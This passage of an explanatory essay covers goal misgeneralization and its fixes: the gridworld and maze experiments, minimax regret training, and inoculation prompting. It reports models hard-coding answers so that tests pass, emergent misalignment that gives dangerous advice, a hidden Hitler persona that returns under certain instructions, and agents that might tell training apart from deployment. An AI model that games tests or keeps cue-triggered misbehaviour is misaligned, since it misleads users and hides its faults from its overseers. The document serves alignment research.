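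Tagliabue and Dung also built something close to a price test, as part of research into whether AI systems have welfare. A model could move between four rooms and reply to the letters in them. One room had letters about its favourite topics, and the other three had letters containing coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. In one condition, the model received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter its favourite room, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. In another, the model earned coins for entering a room, and it earned the least for entering its favourite.

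Tagliabue and Dung report that the models' stated preferences generally matched their choices, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. This suggests that some of the preferences are more than a habit of naming certain topics when asked. However, the models had no assigned task, so spending coins did not set back any goal they had been given.

The researchers could test for a default drive by giving the model a scored task and deducting part of the score for each visit to its favourite room. They would have to make clear to the model that the letters there could not help with the task. If the model visited when the deduction was 1% but not when it was 20%, it would be giving up some of its score for something other than its assigned goal. If it never visited, its favourite topics would be only what it turns to when it has nothing else to do.

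## Breaking the shared regularities in training

Training discourages a habit only in tasks where the habit loses reward. If an agent fetches a tool from the shed by default, adding more goals that require fetching it won't discourage the habit, however many there are. Setting an old goal in a house where the tool already lies on the workbench would discourage it, because the trip to the shed then wastes time. Designers can therefore add new goals or put old goals in new worlds, as long as the regularity fails there. Moving the coin in some CoinRun levels and adding unanswerable problems to language models' training both helped in this way.

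*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an example without reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking a user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model then asked the right number of questions for expressions with one or three unknowns, but when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The expressions varied across the samples, but the right first step was always to ask something. A single sample with no unknowns would have contradicted this habit, but more samples with two unknowns would not have.

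### Shields and apples

Shah and colleagues also trained agents in a monster gridworld, where they could control whether training included the revealing situation. The grid has 14 by 14 squares and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The monsters chase the agent and have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them. The agent sees the whole grid and can carry up to ten shields, which earn no points. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

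The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but later on, trained agents have often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25-step episodes therefore hardly ever encountered a grid without monsters.

In the tests, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters during training and behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

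Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, so the agents that kept the habit started about 120 million episodes of 25 steps, while the agents trained on 200-step episodes started only about 15 million. But nearly all of the 25-step episodes ended while there were still monsters.

The result is unlikely to be chance, because Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each. But the preference for shields was only partial. Shah and colleagues place the 25-step agents in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters. Longer episodes change the number of monster-free grids, but they also give a shield more time to be useful. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping episodes at 25 steps and starting some without monsters.

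These agents had no goal input, so although the experiment shows how to correct a habit of collecting a useful means, it doesn't show how well the correction would transfer from one stated goal to another.

### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

In the monster gridworld, the researchers knew which situation was missing. The training methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared with ordinary training look for such situations automatically. They use regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the agent can expect there:

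G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. The table gives the regret of a mouse that always runs to the top left corner of its maze, if reaching the cheese is worth 1 and delay costs nothing.

| Position of the cheese | Best possible return | The mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On the mouse's route to the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
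| Away from the route | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels, so a rare level counts for little. Minimax regret training instead aims to minimize the agent's regret in its worst level. The program selects levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. As the agent improves, its regret on those levels falls and other levels replace them. A mouse that ignored the cheese would soon train mostly on levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

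The program selects levels with high regret rather than low return because return is also low in unsolvable levels. A search for low return could fill training with levels where the cheese is walled off, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on worst-case return can leave the wrong goal in place.

They also prove a bound on the agent's regret. Their policy can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level, with a regret of 0. If training gets within ε of that ideal, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture of those levels, including one in which the cheese is almost never in the corner. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which shortcut the agent might learn.

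A real program can't check every level, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical methods. One draws levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for further training. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into one where the shortcut fails. The researchers ran each method with two ways of finding the best possible return in a level. One took the highest return the agent had achieved there, and the other solved the maze to calculate the exact value.

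In the corner maze, where ordinary training had needed about 10% revealing levels, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with fewer. ACCEL with exact calculation did well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of revealing levels the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000. The simpler method with estimated returns was the least robust overall. With no revealing levels, ACCEL could still succeed if its random changes could create some.

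Keys and chests was the hardest case for estimated returns. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that kept gathering keys in them would waste time. ACCEL with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training, probably because an agent rarely earns a high return by luck in a level with few chests. Suppose the best possible return is 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 and still earns 1. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, which gives the program no basis for selecting the level. Calculating the best possible return exactly avoids this problem, but it requires a program that can solve the task perfectly, and few realistic tasks have one.

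The mouse had only one goal. If the stated goal were part of the level, the program would search for combinations of goal and world in which the agent does badly. This should work best for defaults that ruin the task. A needless 10-step trip, by contrast, reduces the discounted return by only about 1% when the discount factor is 0.999. The program would rank such levels below any in which the agent fails outright, and an agent that always made the trip could still satisfy the guarantee with ε = 0.01.

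Regret-based training, like XLand's task filter, leaves out unsolvable tasks, because every policy has zero regret on them unless the reward favours stopping.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, designers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples without otherwise changing them, then omit the request when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model answered unrelated questions in the same way. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, though it still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the trained model wrote in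 Spanish without capitals.

Every training answer was in Spanish, and ordinary training made this shared regularity part of the model's default behaviour. With the added instruction, the model can fit the same answers by learning to write Spanish when asked, so the behaviour depends on the goal input instead of the default. Goal-free guidance, which strengthened the goal's influence in Minecraft, is applied only after training and leaves the default in the network.

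Tan and colleagues suggest that the request works by making the behaviour less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the request and 95% with it. The request then reduces the surprise, measured as log₂(1/p), from 6.6 bits to 0.07 bits, so training has little left to correct. Their other experiments support this. Instructions unrelated to the behaviour gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. The same approach worked less well with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

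An agent like XLand's would have no such associations, because it starts training with random weights. If the phrase "fetch the tool first" accompanied every training goal, the agent could not learn what the phrase meant. Goals without the phrase would be unfamiliar inputs, and the reward would not determine how the agent responded to them. To give the phrase a meaning, the designers would have to leave it out of some episodes and make fetching the tool lower the agent's reward in those episodes.

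A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method in four settings. In one, Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and all the others scored 0 to 2. The test reviews had the opposite pattern. When the training instruction stated that reviews in the ambiance category score higher, the model relied on this link much less in the test. The best wording of the instruction restored most of the accuracy lost because of the link.

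In another setting, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer, with prompts that requested such programs. They tried four versions of the request. With two of these, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training, even though all of its examples were hard-coded. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without adopting the hard-coding.

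In most of the tests, the requests that brought out the behaviour most strongly before training also worked best in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. However, Qwen-2-7B never hard-coded anything in response to the requests before training, yet the requests still protected it. Either the surprise explanation is incomplete or the model learned to follow the requests early in training.

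Small changes in wording can also have effects that are hard to foresee. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less likely to agree with users' wrong answers later, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models they tested became more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour on request.

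### How the behaviour comes back

A model that learns to write insecure code often becomes harmful in unrelated ways, such as by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated it by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. But when they later told the model "You write secure code", some of the harmful behaviour returned, even though this instruction seems to ask for the opposite.

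Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same problem in several settings. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all required an unusual answer format, which the tests also used. After this training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without an instruction, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. When tested with the training instruction, these successfully inoculated models gave it almost every time. Some also gave it often when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

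The behaviour now depended on the instruction, but more on its general form than its meaning. Training had not ruled this out, because no example showed that the word "never" should make a difference. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating the training instruction likewise often failed to prevent harmful behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction brings back more of the behaviour when it produces an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produces.

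The behaviour spreads further in some experiments than in others. When Dubiński and colleagues used a different instruction for the Hitler examples, the persona returned only under very similar instructions. They also trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning than training on another model's answers. Under the training instruction, it then gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of test questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite instructions. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic found inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in its own reinforcement training, but the Dubiński results suggest that some misalignment could remain and appear only when particular cues are present.

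The effect of counterexamples can also be limited to the context in which they appear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to put its answer in a code template. The ordinary conversations had evidently taught it to behave well in conversations without removing what it had learned from the code. Similarly, if the tool is useless only in outdoor tasks, a robot may still learn to fetch it in every indoor task.

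Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, combined inoculation with counterexamples. They point out that if every example requests the unwanted behaviour, the model never sees the desired behaviour alone and without that request. They therefore set aside 5% of the examples, which showed only the desired behaviour, and repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. These examples had varied instructions, including a direct negation of the request. The remaining examples showed both behaviours and kept the request.

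In all six of their setups, models showed the unwanted behaviour less often than after ordinary inoculation when the instructions didn't ask for it. On average, they also kept more of the desired behaviour. The benefit was smaller when the researchers repeated the same clean examples equally often but left the request on all of them, so the improvement came partly from showing clean behaviour in the contexts where the model was meant to produce it. Errors in choosing the clean examples made the results worse, because examples with the unwanted behaviour then appeared without the request. The method also left more unwanted behaviour than training entirely on clean examples, and an explicit request could still elicit it.

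*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written request with a learned label that ordinary typed text does not reproduce. The method removed the trigger for hard-coding in two of three models but failed on tasks that involved agreeing with wrong answers or writing harassing replies.

### Regularities that designers miss or cannot remove

Designers have to suspect that a regularity exists before they can add a counterexample. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, even if it knew that she preferred video calls. Its designers could have added tasks with video calls, but only if they had thought of it. Many other facts stayed the same throughout its training, such as the absence of a major world war. Researchers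 have overlooked much simpler regularities, even in image classification. Shah and colleagues cite a program for detecting skin cancer that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

Inoculation has the same difficulty because someone has to describe the unwanted behaviour, but the description can be general. Tan and colleagues' instruction about a malicious assistant also worked when the training examples only expressed unusual tastes in art and music. Regret-based training does not require the designers to name the shortcut, but the level generator must be able to produce a level where the shortcut fails. XLand's training generator made no inescapable pits, and its grammar cannot express "leave everything where it is", so no search over its levels would have found either such a pit or such a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learned world models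 as a way to train in a wider range of situations. The designers would still need a correct reward for those situations, and reward errors are especially likely in rare situations that nobody has examined.

Shah and colleagues discuss a different approach, in which the system keeps many models that fit the training data and asks a person to decide when they disagree. When given the goal "wait by the door", one model might fetch the tool while another stayed put, and the disagreement would alert the designers to a regularity they had missed. But if the habit is much easier to learn than the intended rule, all the models may share it and agree on the wrong action. A system that acts only when every conceivable model agrees may ask for help too often to be useful.

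Some regularities are part of training itself. Designers can't leave out the score, because the learning algorithm can't learn from an episode without one. However they calculate the score, an agent can do well by pursuing it. Minimax regret training can't remove this strategy either, because it calculates regret from the same score. An agent that always obtained the highest possible score would have a regret of 0 in every level, including levels where the score rewards the wrong thing.

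Inoculation could at least make pursuing the score depend on an instruction. In one of their requests, Wichers and colleagues told the model that it was being judged on whether its code passed the test, and that it should make sure the test passed even if the solution wasn't general. A model trained this way has less reason to learn to pursue test results when nobody mentions them. The experiment measured only hard-coding, so it doesn't show whether such an instruction would also limit a broader tendency to look for whatever raises the score.

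Whether the agent is in training is at least as hard to vary. Designers can make training tasks resemble real use, with the same tools, users and interruptions, so the agent has fewer cues to tell them apart. But they can't include examples of what an agent should do when no training will follow, because any example they train on is part of training.

Removing a regularity can also harm useful behaviour, such as a robot's general skill at grasping. In GPT-4.1, inoculation against Spanish also weakened the model's tendency to write in capital letters, which the researchers wanted to keep. The outcome was better in the monster gridworld, where agents trained on longer episodes learned when shields were useful and did not stop collecting them altogether.

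Whether an agent learns a condition of this kind depends on whether it can recognise the exception. Suppose designers add inescapable pits to XLand, so that 5% of low areas are traps. That is well above the 1 in 80 at which the 10-step detour in the earlier example becomes worthwhile. If traps look like any other low area, the agent should learn to avoid all low areas, and it will waste 10 steps on each detour in a world without traps. If traps have visibly steeper walls, the agent can learn to avoid only those and take the short route elsewhere.
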